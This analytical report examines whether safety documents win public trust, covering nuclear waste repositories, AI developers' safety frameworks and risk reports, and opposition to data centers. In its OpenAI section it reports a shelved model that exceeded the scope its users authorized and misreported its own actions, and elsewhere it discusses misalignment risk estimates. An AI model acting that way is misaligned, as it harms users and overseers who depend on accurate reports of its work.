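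American nuclear power plants had a voluntary program that apparently worked better than Responsible Care. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Under Responsible Care, a bad self-assessment led at most to an offer of help.

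### Three places to bury nuclear waste

A company that wants to bury spent nuclear fuel has to show that the fuel will stay isolated for up to hundreds of thousands of years. Neither residents nor regulators will be around long enough to see whether the company was right.

Finland and Sweden chose practically the same design for their nuclear waste repositories. The Swedish Courts' *Case no. 2764 2765 22* describes copper canisters about 500 meters down in the bedrock, each surrounded by bentonite clay, so that canister, clay and rock all act as barriers. France plans to bury its waste in a layer of clay rock. *The roles of the state and social licence to operate* (Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues, 2020) compares the three projects, and *Trust, mistrust and distrust as blind spots of Social Licence to Operate* (Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues, 2021) adds further survey results. Where two French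 figures appear below, the second comes from the 2021 article.

| | Eurajoki, Finland | Östhammar, Sweden | Bure area, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the repository | Posiva, which nuclear operators own | SKB, which nuclear operators own | Andra, a state agency |
| Local veto | Until the government's decision in principle | Until the last stage of siting | None |
| Residents who trust the repository's safety | 41% | 86% | 78% or 57% |
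| Residents who trust the builder's information | 57% | 76% | 63% or 60% |

The surveys used different methods in different years, so small differences between their results aren't meaningful. Still, believing that a repository is safe is clearly different from accepting it. The Finnish project met little opposition in a town where fewer than half the residents trusted its safety, while the French project led to clashes between protesters and police in an area where most residents did trust it. Some of the French protesters came from elsewhere, which explains part of the mismatch between trust and opposition.

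In Sweden and Finland, the nuclear waste companies found a willing town before they had finished arguing that its rock was suitable. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) traces how this happened. Both companies first searched for sites based on geology and ran into protests. Sweden's SKB stopped its test drilling in 1985, and in 1992 it wrote to every municipality in the country to ask for volunteers. Finland's Posiva concluded in 1999 that its four candidate sites differed mainly in how willing the residents were, and that the two towns with nuclear plants were the most willing. Both companies looked for towns that were already willing, so their safety documents can't have created that willingness.

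#### Eurajoki leaves it to the regulator

Eurajoki opposed a nuclear waste repository throughout the 1980s but had changed its position by the mid-1990s, largely for the money. In 2010, almost a third of its tax revenue came from Posiva and TVO, the company that runs the local nuclear plant. The environmental assessment, which was the main forum for public discussion in the late 1990s, did not cover safety. Loviisa, the rival candidate, asked for funds so that towns could review Posiva's plans independently, but received none.

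When Posiva applied for its construction license, Eurajoki relied entirely on the national regulator's judgment of the safety case and added no conditions. Residents would probably have approved, since 82 percent trusted the regulator as a source of information. That figure comes from a later survey than the 41 percent who trusted the repository's safety, so some of the gap may reflect changed opinions. Residents of a town that depends on nuclear power may also share doubts with an interviewer that they don't raise in public. Either way, the safety case satisfied the regulator, and the town's acceptance depended on taxes and on trust in that regulator.

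#### Östhammar hires its own experts

Östhammar could apply for money from a fund that Swedish reactor owners pay into, and it used the money to review the safety case independently. It began in 1995 with seven local politicians and a secretary, helped by four civil servants, and commissioned a regional university to review SKB's work. Before it allowed site investigations, it made SKB agree to give it unlimited access to the results and to summarize them for residents in plain language. Later it set up separate groups for safety and environmental effects, hired consultants, and trained its representatives in subjects from thermodynamics to environmental ethics.

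In January 2018, the two bodies that review applications for nuclear waste repositories under Swedish law disagreed about SKB's plans for spent fuel. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority endorsed the plans, as its *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel* records. The Land and Environment Court approved the site, the rock and the clay, but wanted more evidence about the copper canisters and long-term safety. In SKB's *The Land and Environment Court’s statement in the environmental licensing process*, managing director Eva Halldén admitted that the company had "not been able to answer the court's questions" about the canister in full. World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository* describes both opinions as positive, which is hard to reconcile with SKB's account.

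Östhammar cancelled a planned referendum because the government would not be asking for the municipality's answer soon, according to MKG, a review office run by Swedish environmental groups. SKB submitted more material in 2019. The municipal council voted for the repository in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022, with a court permit and further safety reviews still to come, according to the Government of Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022).

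MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* argues that the council may have decided on inadequate evidence, because copper that had spent 20 years in repository conditions showed corrosion that contradicts the safety case's assumptions. MKG may be right about the copper, and a town that reviews a safety case can still reach the wrong decision. But in Sweden the objection was public, and the councillors knew of it when they voted.

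Östhammar already had a nuclear plant and liked the industry, so the town's openness, which is sometimes credited for its residents' high trust, may not fully explain it. The surveys behind the Swedish figures also date from 2012 to 2018, too early to show how people reacted to the dispute over the canisters. Slides on Östhammar's role from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2024) list defined roles, financing, transparency, a local presence and an active part in the whole process as the key factors. They do not list the quality of SKB's safety case.

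#### Bure has no veto

Around Bure, a village in a poor rural part of eastern France, many residents assumed that the experts would not build a nuclear waste repository there unless it was safe. They relied on their trust in the experts rather than on the safety documents, and the French have great faith in their engineers. They have less faith in officials' honesty. In a national survey, 76.5 percent trusted the competence of the nuclear safety authorities, but only 40 percent trusted the regulator to tell the truth about nuclear risks.

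The conflict over the Bure repository was largely about how the site was chosen, the money paid to the area, and the scope of the public debate. A more thorough safety case would not have answered complaints about any of these. The departments around Bure had volunteered in the 1990s to host an underground laboratory, and residents then watched the laboratory become the only candidate for the repository. "We've been conned," one mayor told Lehtonen and colleagues. Each of the two departments receives 30 million euros a year in support, which many people there call a bribe. When the state held a public consultation in 2013 and 2014, opponents blocked the meetings, complaining that the debate no longer covered whether the project was needed. The organizers replaced the meetings with online expert discussions.

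### A question outside the mandate

A Canadian regulator faced a similar problem in Peterborough, Ontario, where the company BWXT wanted permission to make nuclear fuel pellets at an existing plant. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission scheduled a hearing for March 2020 and invited written comments. *Written submission from Sarah Thomson* (Thomson, 2020) describes an open house that commission staff held that January. Thomson lived within a kilometer of the plant, which is across from a school. Attendees asked why the company should make pellets in the middle of a community rather than somewhere more isolated. By her account, staff answered at least three times that they had no mandate to consider location or a social license.

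This is one opponent's account, and the staff may have been describing the law correctly. The commission's published mandate covers health, safety, security and the environment. Its engineers could check whether the plant would be safe enough at that site, but the residents wanted to know why it had to be there. Thomson did not dispute that the industry was highly regulated, but she thought something unforeseen could still go wrong, and then the plant's distance from a school would matter.

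She also objected that staff had recommended approval before they heard from residents. She asked the commission to refuse permission for the pellets, take location into account, and help negotiate and enforce agreements with communities before companies finalize their projects. In Sweden, a resident could have taken the same question to a municipal council with the power to refuse permission.

### When a safety document earns trust

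A document deserves more trust when someone other than its author can check it. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because federal law required plants to publish their releases, and in many industries no such data exist. Residents don't have to do the checking themselves, but they need someone they trust who has the money and access to do it properly. In Eurajoki, only the regulator filled that role. Lehtonen and colleagues worry that people can trust an institution too much, and they think Sweden's arrangements built confidence partly by giving suspicious readers an official role. Finnish regulators, by contrast, argued that overseeing Posiva's own safety monitoring would suggest that they mistrusted the company, which might make the public mistrust the project too. People in the Finnish industry, however, regretted having so few critics, because criticism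 would have made their projects more credible.

Disclosing bad news should also help, because if a company never admits a weakness, readers can't tell whether its plant is safe or its report is just well written. SKB's admission about the canisters gave the people of Östhammar something specific to ask about, and the project survived. But one case isn't enough to show that candor wins acceptance, and a company with a worse problem might well lose its project by admitting it, which would be a good result for the residents.

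A town's power to refuse a project affects what the company is willing to write and for whom. SKB promised Östhammar full access and plain language mainly because it needed the town's consent. Eurajoki also had a veto but used it to bargain for tax revenue rather than to question the safety case, so a veto does not guarantee that anyone reads the document closely. But residents without one may have no way to act on what they find, even if they read every page.

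Safety documents help least when people object to something other than the risk, as many did at Bure and Peterborough. They can also raise acceptance for reasons unrelated to a site's safety. The governance letter in the Australian experiment raised acceptance without any evidence that the mine was safe, and companies that polluted more than their peers could join Responsible Care. If neighbors become more accepting after a company publishes a safety document, the company has learned something about its relations with them, but the regulator still has to check whether the plant is safe.

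## Do AI developers use safety documents to seek legitimacy?

Östhammar's councillors studied SKB's safety case because they had to decide whether to accept a nuclear waste repository. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also publish long documents about the dangers of their products, but they don't need a town's consent to release a model. They may write these documents to find and limit the dangers, to win public trust, or both.

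### What the companies publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They also publish a report on each major new model's tests, abilities and risks, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card and Google calls a model card. In 2026 Anthropic added risk reports, which cover its models together and give its argument for how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe.

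| Document | Examples | Readers who can make most use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Regulators, other developers, the company's own staff |
| System card or model card | One for each major model | Customers, researchers, journalists |
| Risk report | Anthropic's reports of February and August 2026 | Outside reviewers, regulators |
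| Posts and help pages | Announcements of new policies, tests and safety teams | Users, officials, the general public |

The last column is inferred from the contents, because the companies seldom name their intended readers. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists that recommends the full text to readers who can tolerate very formal prose. Most people will see only a summary. On the day the report came out, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors about the report's claims on the speed of the company's research.

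The risk reports are the closest of these documents to a safety case. Anthropic released a pilot report on the models it had deployed by summer 2025, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own policy. Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible," and published an internal and an outside review with the report. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before the company launches a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds, but the company could write the safety case without publishing it.

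### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act now requires some safety documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice send the regulator a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where necessary.

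California's law requires more public disclosure. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

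A framework or a model report is therefore now part of a developer's legal license, so it is hard to infer a company's motives from the fact that it published one. But all three companies had published a framework by May 2024, before any of these laws applied. They also still go beyond compliance in places, for example by letting outsiders see internal data.

### Two explanations

If the documents exist to control risk, they should look different from documents that exist to win acceptance.

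| | If they control risk | If they win acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company writes them before it deploys a model and revises them when tests find something new | They appear when the company faces criticism, a new bill or a sale of shares |
| Audience | People who can check the claims or stop a release | Customers, investors, officials and the public |
| Bad news | The company reports it even when it is embarrassing | The company omits it, softens it or buries it in reassurance |
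| Cost | The company delays or gives up something because of what it found | The company rewrites the commitment when keeping it becomes expensive |

Both explanations can be true of the same document. The pulp mill that bought a $13 million odor system wanted to pacify its neighbors, and the system did get rid of the smell. An AI developer could likewise test its models more carefully because it wants people to trust it. Disclosing bad news can also be good public relations, since readers may trust a company more when it admits a mistake. Cost is the most informative of the four tests because a company that only wants approval can usually find a cheaper way to get it.

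Developers may also publish safety documents because they fear lawsuits. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records of safety work can reduce a developer's liability and give it a competitive advantage. American courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, which can mean doing more than its competitors do. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's operator at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A developer that documents its tests can offer the records as evidence of reasonable care. But the documents also record the dangers it knew about, so fear of lawsuits could make a company's lawyers want less detail as well as more.

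### Borrowed authority

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is the fullest study of how these companies write about safety. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm," "trust" and "accountability," and collected the top 25 relevant results for each company, 75 documents in all. They used critical discourse analysis, a method for examining how language gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem normal. They sorted the texts by subject, coded recurring framings, and looked for assumptions and omissions across the set.

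De and colleagues found that the companies wrote a great deal about responsibility but spread it among developers, governments and users, and seldom made clear who would answer for an actual harm. The companies welcomed regulation while trying to limit it. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible," and Google warned that the wrong liability rules might "place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety." The companies also presented safety as work that cannot be finished before release because, in OpenAI's words, "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." De and colleagues conclude that this language presents the companies as the natural stewards of AI and makes outside control seem less necessary.

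The companies also invited participation. OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI "should have a significant say" in how it develops, and presented gradual release as a way to involve people. This resembles a mining company consulting the community after ordering the equipment, because the product is already in use when users report problems, though the company may still fix them.

This is good evidence of how the companies talk in public, but weaker evidence of their motives. A company that controlled its risks well would also describe its tests, name its experts and object to a badly drafted bill. Vagueness about who pays for harm is more suspicious, but a nuclear operator's safety case doesn't settle that question either; in the United States, a 1957 law settles it. The sample also leans toward lighter material, with 38 blog-style updates and 28 opinion pieces but only nine help or research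 documents. De and colleagues finished collecting it in July 2025, before Anthropic published its first full risk report. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalize beyond these texts.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) makes a more specific argument about the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. First, the model drafts an answer, criticizes it against a written principle and revises it, and the company trains the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, an AI model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles, and those choices guide further training. The principles came from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

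Abiri calls this method "a clear bid to gain our trust and establish legitimacy." Sociologists have observed that new organizations imitate older ones that people already accept. Abiri thinks Anthropic does this by using the word "constitution" to borrow the standing of a national founding document. In Suchman's terms, Anthropic is seeking cognitive legitimacy, which comes from seeming familiar and natural. De and colleagues found similar borrowing in Anthropic's comparison of its model tests to radiation monitoring at nuclear plants and test flights of new aircraft. That comparison leaves out the regulator, which can close a nuclear plant or ground an aircraft without the company's consent.

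Abiri doubts that the bid for legitimacy can fully succeed, because people can read the principles but still can't see why a model gave a particular answer. He also objects that a private company chose the principles, whereas constitutions usually draw their authority from the political community they govern. Anthropic has admitted much of this second point, writing of the "outsized role" that developers play in selecting these values. In a 2023 experiment, it asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles or propose their own. Abiri would go much further and have the public draft a constitution that developers had to use in training every frontier model in the country.

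His argument that the constitution is a bid for trust rests mainly on Anthropic's choice of words and its position as a company that wants little oversight. He has no evidence from inside the company, and he was writing about the constitution as it stood by early 2025, which Anthropic replaced with a much longer one in January 2026. Still, the constitution is the clearest example of a document whose principles change how a model behaves and whose name and publication may also win trust.

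### Scores for promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Four of the commitments concerned public trust, so the companies were openly seeking acceptance, as the government had asked them to. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked what each company had disclosed about them by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

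OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. The average was 53 percent. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 percent.

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports uses its models are not suitable for | 15 |
| It shares risk information with the government | 2 |
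| It gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described its models' abilities, which is also a form of advertising. OpenAI, despite its high total, got no credit for reporting limitations. Both results are what one would expect of companies that want to look good. But a company trying to win over the general public would have a strong reason to explain the technology to citizens, and no company got credit for doing so. The disclosures were probably aimed at customers and specialists.

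The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the average would be only about 21 percent even if the other five companies had all matched the top score of 66.7 percent.

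The scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security would get zero if it published nothing about it, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Neither the scores nor the commitments can show what the companies would have done without the commitments. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care's promises with federal pollution data, but no comparable data exist for AI.

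### The pause that Anthropic gave up

A commitment to stop is the most demanding one a developer can make, and Anthropic used to have one. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, whether or not other companies did the same. An exception in place from October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, regards this as a weakening of the policy.

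Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. The argument has some force, because the public may gain very little if Anthropic stops and a competitor builds the same dangerous model a few months later. By contrast, when a pulp mill cleans up, its neighbors breathe cleaner air even if a mill in the next state does not clean up.

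But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment. It changed the commitment as its models were growing more capable and a pause was becoming more likely to put it at a disadvantage, as the acceptance explanation predicts. A safety promise offers little protection if it lasts only until competition makes it hard to keep. On the other hand, Anthropic published the change and was criticized for it, whereas a company that cared only about appearances could have left the wording in place and found reasons never to apply it.

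The new policy put more weight on disclosure, including the regular risk reports. Anthropic thus replaced a promise to act with a duty to inform, and the usefulness of that duty depends on how honestly the company reports.

### Bad news in the risk reports

Anthropic's August 2026 report contained plenty of bad news. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." It disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also had less confidence in its judgment that automated research posed a low risk, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, wrote in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was grateful for alarming information that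 Anthropic "did not have to disclose," but cautioned that it might have left out the worst. He also complained that Anthropic conceded several of his objections without changing its conclusions.

Outside reviewers had found weaknesses in the reasoning before. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found it inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, such as its own tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

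The dispute over the August report was more serious. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

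The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it was misleading because it presented a close call as reassuring. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. The number two mattered because Anthropic's own policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

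A separate study that METR published the same day estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was highly uncertain, and according to Brinsa, a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. The AP (2026) story brought the finding to general news readers, which is uncommon for a 186-page report.

Anthropic made this criticism possible by giving METR access to scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented." A company interested only in acceptance would probably not invite an evaluator to check its most awkward claim and then let it publish the findings two weeks before a share offering. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic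 in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. Both reasons may be genuine. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it is dangerous too, and the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, so we can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more.

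The terms of access affect how far readers can rely on such reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. However, the public may never hear of the reviews a company does veto. For the November study, METR had the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

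Whether fast progress counts as bad news also depends on the reader. Someone worried about losing control of AI would find a doubling alarming. An investor might find it attractive, since a company whose models help to build better models could get ahead of its competitors. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than its observations of current ones. Securities law requires companies to disclose important risks to investors, so these statements aren't clear evidence of either motive. The August wording is harder to explain as a pitch to investors, who might have liked a higher number. It looks more like reassurance for readers who worry about safety, or caution about an estimate the company thought was too high.

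### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to add the model, which could do more complex work with less human help, to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

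OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Alignment tests check whether a model does what people intend. One of the two evaluated whether the model stayed within the scope that users had authorized, and the other evaluated how it reported the actions it had taken.

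This is the best evidence here that safety testing can set a developer back. OpenAI lost a planned product in a highly competitive market and told a national newspaper that its new model was in some ways worse than the old one. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap lasted only weeks. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

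It isn't clear how much the published documents influenced OpenAI's decision. Jain spoke of the company's standards, which OpenAI could have applied without publishing a framework. A written standard may still have made it easier for the safety staff to say no, and would have made it more embarrassing to overrule them. The public had no part in the decision. OpenAI changed its plans because of its own tests, and outsiders learned of the problem only after it had decided, whereas Rockwood changed its plans at the Salar de Atacama after an agency and local communities had objected. The result may be just as good for users, but it depends on the company continuing to set high standards and apply them.

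### A statement the day before the share offering

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signed statement accuses Anthropic of seeking legitimacy by using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that can improve itself.

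The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which accompanied the statement, charges, in Constantin's summary, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge is consistent with the company's filings. The second is accurate, though the statement's word "quietly" does not fit well with a policy that Anthropic published. The third is more disputable, because Anthropic asked for changes to a California bill in 2024 but endorsed the state's 2025 bill on safety frameworks before it passed.

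The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, along with people who want AI development to slow down and people who want it to speed up. Some signers have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company.

In Suchman's terms, this is an attack on moral legitimacy. The signers object that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match the character it claims; they don't deny that its models are useful. They acknowledge that its competitors are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company." A developer that had never promised to pause could not have faced the second charge. Published commitments give critics a standard to hold a company to, which is useful to the public. But if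 critics punish only companies that make promises, other developers may promise less.

The statement didn't stop the sale. *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so Anthropic clearly had its economic license. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Neither the amount raised nor the number of signatures measures what the public thinks, since investors buy shares for the expected return and the signers were self-selected.

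### Do the documents change anyone's mind?

Wang and colleagues scored companies, Abiri interpreted a constitution, and De and colleagues analyzed texts. None of them asked readers whether the documents increased their trust in a developer, so the effect of safety documents on public trust is still an open question. De and colleagues suggest studying it in future with surveys and controlled experiments.

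Such a test could follow the Australian experiment that used letters from an invented mining company. Researchers could randomly assign people to read different summaries of the same system card. One version might describe only the tests a model passed, another could add a failure, and a third could add an outside reviewer's criticism. The study could then measure trust in the developer, acceptance of the model's release, and understanding of the risk. Understanding matters most for judging the documents. If people who read only about passed tests trusted the company more but understood the risk less, any resulting increase in acceptance would be less informed.

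A system card might raise trust less than the mining company's letter about governance did, because it usually gives readers no committee to join and no way to object before release. It might raise trust more among people who use the product every day and want a reason to feel comfortable with it. Anthropic and OpenAI could run this experiment themselves at little cost, and publishing the results would help show what the companies want the documents to achieve.

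## Do communities that host AI data centers grant or refuse a social license?

AI developers train and run their models in data centers, industrial buildings full of computers. People can often object to a data center before it is built, although they can't object to an AI model before its developer releases it. According to Gradient Flow, a newsletter on AI, one complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, takes a minute and 42 seconds to drive past at 70 miles an hour, which makes it about two miles long. Like a mine, a data center has a fixed site, local permits and neighbors who bear its burdens. It also meets the conditions that gave neighbors some power over pulp mills, because people can see and hear it and local officials can often refuse it permission.

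### What the neighbors object to

A large data center may need new power lines, substations and power plants. A utility normally recovers the cost from its customers, so households can pay part of it unless the state regulator makes the data center pay. If a utility spent $300 million on equipment for one data center and recovered half of that from 500,000 households, each household would pay $300, and more if the data center closed early. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, said of such costs (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

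People also worry about how much water data centers use. AI chips run hot, and older cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water in hot weather. Newer systems recirculate a liquid in a closed loop and need far less water. Gradient Flow considers electricity the bigger problem and says some newer data centers may use less water than nearby golf courses. But water use varies by facility, so residents have good reason to ask how much the one proposed for their town would use.

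Residents often couldn't get those figures. Nondisclosure agreements barred some local officials from naming the developer or its customer, or revealing how much electricity the project would use. Contractors and workers leaked the news anyway, and by then many residents had concluded that their council was working with the company in secret. Companies routinely use such agreements, so they may not have meant to deceive residents, but the secrecy still made the process look unfair. In Australian mining, perceived fairness was the strongest predictor of trust.

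People near a data center also complain about constant humming and the loss of farmland. Wisconsin residents remember that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised 13,000 jobs and created about 1,000. But the benefits can be substantial. Gradient Flow puts Microsoft's expected 2026 property taxes in Mount Pleasant, a Wisconsin village of about 28,000 people, at $19.6 million, or $700 per resident. A project may also employ about 500 well-paid construction workers for two to six years, but it needs far fewer once running.

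### A refusal in Michigan and an approval in Virginia

A developer that wants to build on farmland usually needs the local government to rezone it, and the elected board can vote no. In 2025 the developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center for OpenAI and Oracle in Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan. The township board voted 4 to 1 in September against rezoning the land. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land, and in October the township settled rather than keep fighting a much richer opponent.

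The settlement let the project go ahead, and in return the developer offered about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects. The money resembles a mining company's benefit agreement, except that this community's representatives had already refused the project, and their refusal changed only its cost. The lawsuit may have had merit, so the township might have lost even with more money for lawyers. But Gradient Flow argues that such cases strengthen the belief that a wealthy company can override a democratic vote. It also argues that a larger payment can make people more suspicious because it looks like an attempt to buy their consent.

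Near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia, residents fought their county government, which supported a 2,100-acre data center project. Voters removed the county board's chair in a 2023 primary, but the outgoing board approved the rezoning that December. Opponents sued, and in 2025 a judge voided the approval because the county had not given proper public notice. S&P Global reports that the developer QTS abandoned the project in July 2026. In both places, a lawsuit overturned the elected board's decision.

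Local governments can also pass a moratorium, a temporary ban that gives officials time to write rules. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that most states had at least one city or county moving to pause construction. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). On 14 July, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, with a pause of up to a year. Lawmakers in 14 other states had considered similar bills by then, but six bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another.

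### How many projects has opposition stopped?

The latest count comes from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at $64 billion. Johnson also gives a total of $271 million since 2024, but "million" must be a mistake for "billion".

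Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the political risks of data centers, uses a broader measure that includes delays. Its figures come from *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* (2025), *Q1 2026* (2026) and, for the second quarter of 2026, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| What the organization counted | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
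| Blocked or delayed | Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| Blocked or delayed | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Blocked or delayed | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Stopped over community opposition | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 | Not given |
| Stopped over community opposition | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

The last two rows can't be compared with the first three, because a delayed project may still open. The dollar figures are what developers planned to spend, which is much more than they lost, and a developer turned away from one county may spend the same money in another. Data Center Watch also sells detailed versions of its reports, so it benefits when companies worry about opposition. Still, both organizations counted more disrupted projects in 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.

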